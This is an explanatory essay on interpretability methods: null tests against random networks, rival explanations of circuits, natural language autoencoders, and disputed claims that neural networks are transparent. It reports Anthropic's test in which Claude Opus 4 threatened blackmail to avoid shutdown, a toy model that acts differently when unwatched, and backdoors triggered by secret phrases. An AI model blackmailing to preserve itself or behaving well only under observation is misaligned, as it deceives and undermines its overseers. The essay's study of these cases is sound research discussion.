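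Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the output, gave very different maps after either kind of randomization. A method called Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model. People could easily have trusted these maps, because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of why a classifier labeled an image "bird".

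The result closest to Wang's proposal comes from methods that multiply each pixel's value by its gradient. Once the top layers were random, the signs in the resulting maps no longer matched the originals. The sizes still largely matched, and the bird remained visible, because the pixel values shape the product whatever we multiply them by.

Each of Wang's pushes is also a value from the hidden state times a weight. In the earlier example, one dimension of the hidden state is at 20 and the other 2,879 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If we draw a token's weights at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, the large dimension still makes the biggest push, up or down, about 70% of the time. So a dimension may make the biggest push for many different tokens only because its value is large.

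*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a photograph contains only a bird, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. The paper used images with several objects and trained one network to identify a shape and another to identify a digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. A null test is therefore informative only on inputs where learning should make a visible difference.

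### Language models with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions involved, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the hidden states correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict the review's sentiment with some success.

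With the usual 5% threshold, testing the 2,880 dimensions of a gpt-oss hidden state against a meaningless label would produce about 144 "significant" dimensions. A standard statistical correction removes most of these false findings. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that are far above chance but no larger than in a random network. Detecting them requires a comparison with such a network.

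Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on hidden states from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from several randomized versions of each model. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance, and in another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a fresh random embedding each time a token occurred, so that no token had a stable representation.

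They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A large language model described the text on which each feature was active, then used that description to judge which marked words in other passages activated the feature. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models.

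Individual features show why the random models did so well. One was active on the word "tasks", and its description was about responsibilities and jobs. Another was active on "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size. A random network can have such features without representing what either word means. If "tasks" always starts from the same embedding, it will leave a recognizable trace in later layers, and the language model that writes the description supplies the meaning.

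Heap and colleagues then measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers activated on a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly activated on one or a few. So the autoencoders found more abstract features in trained models, but the standard score didn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues say their results don't mean that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from training.

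Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed its dictionary of directions at random values. In another, they fixed the weights that decide when each feature is active. A third version let the directions move, but only while they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On hidden states from Gemma-2-2B, these baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders:

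| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline is only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, which is very large in a space with thousands of dimensions. Good scores for this baseline are therefore weaker evidence against the metrics than good scores for the other two.

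Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others, and tried four autoencoder designs on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7% to 9%. Equally good reconstructions can therefore come from very different sets of directions. Wang's decomposition reconstructs 100% of the hidden state, as it would on any set of perpendicular axes.

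### What the formula returns for a random network

Suppose we fill a hidden state of 2,880 dimensions with random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. The normalized contribution of a typical dimension is then about 0.02, positive or negative, and the largest is about 0.07. We could rank the dimensions, list the top ten and calculate their pushes on every token. Multiplying the normalized contributions by the vector's length would give back the original vector exactly, as it does for a trained model.

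Wang presents universality as a strength and says the result holds regardless of training method. If so, it also holds for untrained networks. The formula's universality and exactness therefore can't be evidence that it has found something a particular network learned.

The formula is still correct for a random network, which has real logits that the pushes divide up correctly. Its values also change when the weights do, so it doesn't have the defect that Adebayo and colleagues found in Guided Backpropagation. But an interpretation of those values, such as the claim that a certain dimension detects punctuation, needs a null test.

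*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several kinds of comparison network. They answer different questions:

| Comparison network | What equally good labels would suggest |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The labels reflect the text or the architecture |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | The labels reflect information the embeddings already contain |
| One block with new random weights | The labels don't depend on what that block learned |
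| A checkpoint from early in training | The labels don't depend on what the model learned later |

None of these requires new training if the developer has published early checkpoints. Someone could label 100 dimensions of a trained model, do the same for 20 randomized copies, and test all the labels on new text. If the trained model's labels do better than those of every copy, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Labels for single words or symbols are the least likely to pass, given what Heap and colleagues found. A label such as "the river sense of 'bank'" would be a better test, because both senses start from the same embedding.

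### Many explanations of one small network

Suppose a label or a circuit passes all of this. Its supporters may still have found only one of several explanations that would have passed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rivals in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They began with a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two ways to compute XOR with simpler logic gates are:

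- Method 1: (A or B) and not (A and B)
- Method 2: (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A, B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods always produce the same output, but for different reasons. When both inputs are 1, method 1 outputs 0 because a gate for "both" switches on. Method 2 has no such gate and outputs 0 because neither of its two detectors switches on.

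The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in it by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of about 536 ways to assign logic gates to the neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each might be running. They tested each place with *interchange interventions*, a form of activation patching in which the output has to change as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 placements with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

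Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had only one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

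A function with only four possible inputs rules out few explanations, so a language model's varied inputs might rule out many more. But a language model also has vastly more parts that could be used to construct rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem may not apply to large models, but think that anyone who believes it doesn't should show why.

The formula for s_d returns one answer for each hidden state only because Wang has already decided to divide the state by coordinate, so this doesn't show that s_d has no rivals. Direct logit attribution divides the same logit by component and is just as exact, and so is Wang's method on a rotated copy of the model.

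### Why rivals survive

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names underspecification and overdetermination as two reasons why explanations can be hard to tell apart. In underspecification, the observations fit several explanations, as the single recorded path fitted both of our two-dimensional machines.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article, and a neuron that controls this choice. If every doctor in our data is a man and every man is a doctor, we can't tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Only a neuron that responds to doctors would suggest that the model is biased. Sentences about male nurses and female doctors would help distinguish the two explanations.

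When a behaviour is overdetermined, several mechanisms in the network could each produce it alone. Testing new sentences may not help then, and researchers need more varied interventions. Using fewer tests can never rule out a rival explanation that passed all the original ones, so a claim tested on one prompt leaves at least as many rivals as the same claim tested on that prompt and a hundred others.

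Interventions have their own weakness because they require a rule that connects the network's activations to the variables in the explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that *causal abstraction*, the framework behind interchange interventions, can yield explanations even for random networks.

A toy network shows how the rule can perform the computation that a claim attributes to a layer. Suppose the first layer copies inputs A and B into the hidden state, and the second layer computes their XOR. Someone claims that the first layer has already computed XOR. If any rule is allowed, they can read the hidden state as "XOR is 1" whenever its two values differ, and change this variable by flipping the copy of A. That also flips the network's output, so the claim passes every interchange intervention, even though the first layer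 only copied the inputs and the researcher's rule computed their XOR.

We could allow only linear rules, which add up weighted values and compare the total with a threshold. The claim then fails, because no linear rule computes XOR from A and B. However, we would also miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly. Restricting the rules therefore excludes some false explanations that looser rules would allow, but it also assumes something about how networks store information.

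Wang's proposal is strict in this sense, since reading one coordinate is about as simple as a rule can be. That protects it from the kind of trick in the example, but it also means the proposed method can't detect anything the model stores across several dimensions.

### What an additive attribution leaves open

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), to the effect that no attribution method can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. A one-variable example shows why such attributions can fail to predict behaviour. The models f(x) = x and g(x) = x(3 − x) both output 0 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 2. If the attributions must add up to the change in output, x receives 2 in both models. But raising x from 2 to 2.5 raises f to 2.5 and lowers g to 1.25. Someone who knew only the attribution couldn't tell which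 would happen.

Theorems about attribution methods don't seem to apply to s_d itself, because its formula contains no output to attribute. The pushes are additive attributions of a logit to the last hidden state, but we know the function that produces the logit from that state, so we can calculate the effect of any change to it directly. The difficulty returns if we use an additive attribution to explain how the prompt or an early layer affected the answer, because the many layers in between could behave like f or like g.

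### Identifying a state without explaining it

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, turn a hidden state into a few phrases of English. One copy of the model writes the description, and another reconstructs the hidden state from it. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation between hidden states.

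Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this reward doesn't test whether a description explains anything. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and also claims that the state is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The list of words may be all the second copy needs to find the right hidden state. If so, deleting the claim about the decision would hardly change the score, and neither would replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, as long as the new words pointed to roughly the same region.

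The developers' measurements give this some support. When they removed claims about the input text from descriptions, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But losing a false claim on a related subject did more harm than losing an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right hidden state, and rewards truth only because true claims tend to be close. The developers didn't run this test on claims about the model's reasoning, and the rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

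Šekrst and Geld therefore propose an *independence* condition. The check on an explanation must be able to refute it, and the training that produced the explanation must not have been able to adapt to the check. They suggest changing the model's state and seeing whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

The developers already do much of this. They advise users to look for recurring themes and to treat descriptions as hypotheses. In one study, the description of a hidden state indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The developers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a hidden state from each version, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept such tests, but point out that they are hardest to do where people most want these tools.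 If we suspect a model of hiding its goals, we have no independent record of those goals to compare with the description.

Together with the vector's length, the normalized contributions in Wang's formula identify the hidden state exactly, which no English description comes close to doing. But the reconstruction would be just as exact if we called a dimension a punctuation detector, a dog detector or anything else, so it can't show that any of these labels is wrong.

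### When rivals may not matter

As Méloux and colleagues note, physicists successfully use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which are based on different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict the output of the XOR network can use either method. On the pragmatic view of explanation, it doesn't matter that another explanation would have served the purpose equally well.

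This is a good reply as long as the rival explanations have the same implications for everything the user plans to do, but they may differ on how to repair the model. If either of two attention heads can produce a harmful behaviour alone, an explanation that names only the first can still predict the model's output correctly. The behaviour will continue if a developer relies on that explanation and disables only the first head.

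Another reply is that when several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest or appeal to other *explanatory virtues*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability. Such criteria do rule out some explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it needs one more node. Our two XOR methods use three gates each if negation is free, and method 1 uses one fewer gate than method 2 if it isn't. In the case of the two attention heads, "the first head did it" and "the second head did it" are equally simple, but the accurate answer is that either head would have been enough.

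Simplicity, like other explanatory virtues, helps us choose between explanations that make predictions and have survived some tests. The formula for s_d is simple, but we can't use it alone to predict anything about a prompt that the model hasn't yet processed.

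## Claims that neural networks are already transparent, and the replies

Others had said before Wang that neural networks are no longer black boxes, or never were. In 2022, a researcher argued that every network is a decision tree. In 2023, a venture capital firm told two governments that the black-box problem was over, and two AI researchers called neural networks "white boxes". These people meant different things by transparency, and some of what they meant is true.

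### Three kinds of transparency

The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in complex computer systems. We can know the algorithm a system follows, how its code carries out that algorithm, or what happened on a particular run with particular hardware and data.

Someone who knows the algorithm of an income tax program can tell us that it charges 20% on income above 10,000. Someone who knows the code can point to the lines that do this. Someone with the record of one run can see that a clerk typed 52,000 instead of 25,000, which we couldn't learn from the rule or the code. But the record isn't enough to identify the rule, just as one path wasn't enough to distinguish our two machines, because a flat rate of about 16% would produce the same tax of 8,400.

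For a language model, "the algorithm" could mean two things. One is the procedure for running any transformer, which engineers wrote into the code. The other is the computation that the trained weights perform within that procedure, for example to identify Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Nobody wrote this second algorithm because, as Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

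With an open-weight model, we know the first algorithm, can read the code and can record every run in full, but we don't know the second algorithm. Wang's trajectory is part of such a record.

### "Recent advancements" that resolved the problem

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objected to it in an open letter that November. According to the Press Herald, its signatories included the heads of the AI companies Replit and Mistral and the e-commerce company Shopify. The programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, also signed.

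The letter acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often describe AI models as black boxes whose logic is not transparent. It then claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and thereby ensured the integrity of open-source models. It didn't specify the advancements.

The firm later repeated the claim in evidence to a UK House of Lords inquiry into large language models. Much of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* defends open-source AI. It argues that academics need open models because they can't afford to build their own, and that heavy regulation would help China. The black-box claim supported this case, since governments would have less reason to worry about published models if anyone could read their reasoning.

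Interpretability researchers rejected the claim outright. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false, and called it "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, also quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus".

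Some of the people behind the claim later acknowledged that it was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had also made the claim at a US Senate forum, did so when pressed. According to *Lies and deception*, the claim was still pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline months later. Carmack said that he hadn't proofread the letter, and that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue."

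In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page that accompanies their book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, nobody involved has asked either government to correct the record. They are not neutral, and neither is *Lies and deception*, which criticizes the firm's campaign against a California AI bill. But their accounts agree, and the most damaging evidence is the signatories' own admissions.

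Some people in AI safety wondered whether interpretability researchers had encouraged the mistake by claiming too much in their paper titles. Others thought this was too generous to the firm, because the researchers had said clearly that a lot of work remained.

Open weights do make a model more transparent than a closed one, and most of the experiments on language models described in earlier sections depended on them. But the letter claimed that we now know the logic behind a model's conclusions, which is the second algorithm. It also inferred that open models have integrity, which doesn't follow. If a developer trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase and then published the weights, everyone could look for this behaviour and still not find it.

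### White boxes

In the 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope called neural networks white boxes. They meant that developers can read and change everything inside a network with almost no effort, which nobody can do with a human brain. Computer security researchers use the term in a similar way, where a "white-box" attacker has the model's weights. Belrose and Pope thought this access made AI much easier to control than people, and they put the risk of catastrophe, excluding deliberate misuse, at about 1%.

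Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, and Nate Soares both replied that having access to a network is not the same as understanding it. A developer can read and change any of a model's billions of weights without knowing what a single one is for. Jonas and Kording had this kind of access to their simulated microprocessor, but it did not show them how the chip worked.

Belrose answered that the argument only requires access to the weights, and that nobody has to know what they mean. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Belrose contrasted this with carrot-and-stick incentives, which are meant to change behaviour from the outside, and thought the argument would hold for almost any kind of AI trained this way.

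A small example shows what each side gets right. Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0, so when both inputs are 1, the output is 0, but we want it to be 1. The slope of the squared error is −2 for each weight, so a step size of 0.25 raises both weights to 0.5. The output is now exactly 1, and we fixed the model without knowing what either input stands for.

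Suppose the first input is 1 when a user asks for help, and the second is 1 when a supervisor is watching. If both were 1 in every training example, the model relies equally on the two, so its output is only 0.5 when a user asks for help with nobody watching.

| User asks for help | Supervisor watching | Output we want | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

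Someone who understood the second weight could have predicted this, but someone who only had access would have had to think of testing the model without a supervisor. After that test, access is enough again, because training on both rows moves the weights toward 1 and 0, which gives the right output in both.

Belrose and Pope could therefore say that developers should simply run more tests. Belrose did argue that developers who could only write prompts for an AI would still have an advantage over someone trying to control a human, because they could run many controlled experiments. Byrnes objected that a future AI might keep learning after its release, so an experiment would be out of date once the AI had learned something new. Belrose replied that the experiments could include letting the AI learn in various environments.

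Byrnes and Belrose also disagreed about whether training would remove a hidden plan. Byrnes pointed out that a person can have a secret desire for years, and think millions of thoughts, without the brain necessarily overwriting it. Belrose asked why we should expect the brain's reward system to erase every secret desire, and how we would know that it doesn't. Neither could settle this by inspecting a network, because nobody knows how to recognize a secret desire in one.

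"White box" is accurate in the sense Belrose and Pope gave it. Using the term to suggest that developers can explain what a model does would be misleading, but Belrose's defence doesn't depend on that claim. Whether access is enough for control depends on how well training generalizes to untested situations, which is a different question from whether anyone can interpret the model.

### A network as a decision tree

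A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A bank might first ask whether an applicant earns more than 30,000, then whether they have missed a payment. People often regard decision trees as a standard example of a transparent system, because we can follow the path to each decision. In 2022, Çağlar Aytekin argued that any neural network is equivalent to a decision tree that gives the same outputs, and hoped that this would help with the black-box problem.

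The idea is easiest to see with ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero. Take a network with one input, x, and two neurons, whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). Each neuron amounts to a question about whether its input is positive:

| Is x above 0? | Is x above 1? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | x |
| Yes | Yes | 2x − 1 |

This tree is exact, and it does make the network transparent. Anyone can see at a glance what the network does at x = 5, or at a value nobody has tried.

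But each additional neuron adds another question and can double the number of paths. With 20 neurons there can be about a million paths, and with 300 about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. 300 neurons are only about 2% of one feed-forward layer in Llama 3.1 8B. Many combinations of answers are impossible, like "no, yes" in the example, but far too many would remain to write down.

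An exact tree for a language model such as Llama would need infinitely many branches, because Llama's neurons use a smooth curve instead of ReLU's two straight pieces. No finite set of straight pieces can reproduce attention either, because attention multiplies values by weights that depend on the input.

We could follow only the path for one prompt instead of writing out the whole tree. But unlike the bank's questions, each question on that path would be whether a weighted sum of thousands of numbers is above zero, and the sums in later layers would depend on the earlier answers. To answer them all, we would have to do the same calculations as the network. The path would end in a linear formula, much like the matrices that Golden computed for one prompt at a time, and just as hard to interpret.

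In Creel's terms, converting a network into a tree rewrites the code. The conversion shows mathematically that neural networks and decision trees are not fundamentally different kinds of function. But people can read a bank's decision tree because it is small and its questions are about things they recognize, and the conversion doesn't give a network either property.

### Black boxes as an excuse

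Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, objects to the phrase "black box" for a different reason. He accepts that nobody understands in detail how a network's weights produce its text, but he argues that AI companies use this mystery to make their products look more impressive, and that it distracts people from decisions the companies could easily disclose.

One of Salvaggio's examples is a safety test by Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails indicating that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In 84% of its responses, it threatened to blackmail him. Salvaggio sees little mystery in this, although news reports treated it as a sign of the mysterious inner workings of AI. He thinks the prompt set up the drama and left the model to choose between blackmail and accepting the shutdown, and the model produced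 text to match the scenario, as it would if asked for a story.

He also distinguishes interpretability, which concerns what happens inside the network, from transparency. By transparency he means that a company shares its training data, how it selected that data, its system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's text) and any changes it makes to what users type or what the model answers. Salvaggio says that when Elon Musk's Grok launched, an instruction in its system prompt to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary" set it apart from other models.

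Activists who criticized black boxes years ago wanted this second kind of openness. They asked what data went into banks' automated loan decisions, and answering that did not require decoding a neural network.

Creel's distinction supports part of this argument. The system prompt is part of the input, so a company that hides it is withholding information about every run. But even a complete record of a run wouldn't contain the training data, which a company can keep secret while publishing the model's weights. Wang's formula starts from the finished hidden state, so it can't be used to trace where that state came from. Companies could disclose the prompt and much of the other information they withhold without any advance in interpretability.

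Salvaggio is less convincing when he says that we already know how language models work because they associate words in a vector space and follow statistical patterns. This describes the first algorithm, and it would be equally true if Claude had accepted the shutdown every time. It doesn't explain why the rate was 84% and not 20%, or whether another model would do the same given the same emails. He also says that what is most common in the training data is most common in the model's text, which may be a fair first guess but leaves out the further training that companies use to change what a model says.

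### What researchers said in 2025 and 2026

If the second algorithm were already known, the people who study these models would presumably know about it. But Leo Gao, who did early work on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work." The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said similar things.

The best-known statement that models are not understood in detail is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He writes that when a model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He compares AI development to growing a plant, because developers choose the conditions but don't design the resulting structure. He notes that people understand many other systems, including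 economies and snowflakes, in principle but not in detail.

He also roughly estimates how much remains to be found. Anthropic's researchers had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, they had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's. They had traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and he expects a model to have millions.

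Amodei is nevertheless optimistic. In one exercise at Anthropic, a team deliberately put a flaw into a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years, researchers will have the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems in a model by 2027. He worries that AI might become extremely powerful before then.

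Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. They guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it would need to be to solve the big problems in AI. Their standard is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could say exactly what every number in the program meant and predict with some confidence what would happen if they changed it. Since their figures are guesses and Amodei's timeline is also a personal judgement, we shouldn't treat the gap between them as a disagreement about measurements.

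Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, used descriptions of individual units to correct an error in Llama 3.1 8B. Many language models at the time said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9, and when asked to explain, they only elaborated on the wrong answer. The researchers had gathered statistics on what text activated each unit in the Llama model and trained another model to summarize those statistics in English. When they asked the Llama model which number was bigger, some of the most active units were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In those contexts, 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing the units for dates and Bible verses made the model answer correctly.

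This comes much closer to an explanation than a list of hidden states does, because it identified a cause and predicted the effect of removing it. Yudkowsky applauded when he saw it, and said he had never before seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. But he added that fixing the same error in a five-line Python program would have been trivial, and that knowing what millions of units are associated with isn't the same as knowing everything one of them means. He and Soares don't say whether suppressing an equal number of unrelated units would have left the wrong answer in place.

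The case counts against a suggestion by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Salvaggio quotes him as saying that we don't understand one another's brains neuron by neuron either, yet we can ask people to explain why they think something. A model can answer such a question too, but in this case its answer didn't help anyone find the error.

Assessments by larger groups of researchers are similar. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the field still had to solve. Its more than two dozen authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and elsewhere, and several of them developed the methods whose limits it discusses. It was published in a journal in September 2025, almost two years after Andreessen Horowitz had called the matter resolved.

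In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would focus on specific safety problems and judge its methods by how well they did on measurable tasks. If a simple probe detects harmful requests better than an elaborate decomposition, the team can use the probe. Other researchers still aim for complete understanding, and Barez and colleagues list the "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches as two of six current directions in the field.

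Their 2026 survey, one of the most recent broad assessments, says plainly that we do not understand how neural networks work. It warns of a growing *interpretability gap* between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. It also treats false confidence as a risk in its own right, because a developer who relies on a partial or mistaken explanation may wrongly decide that a model is safe.
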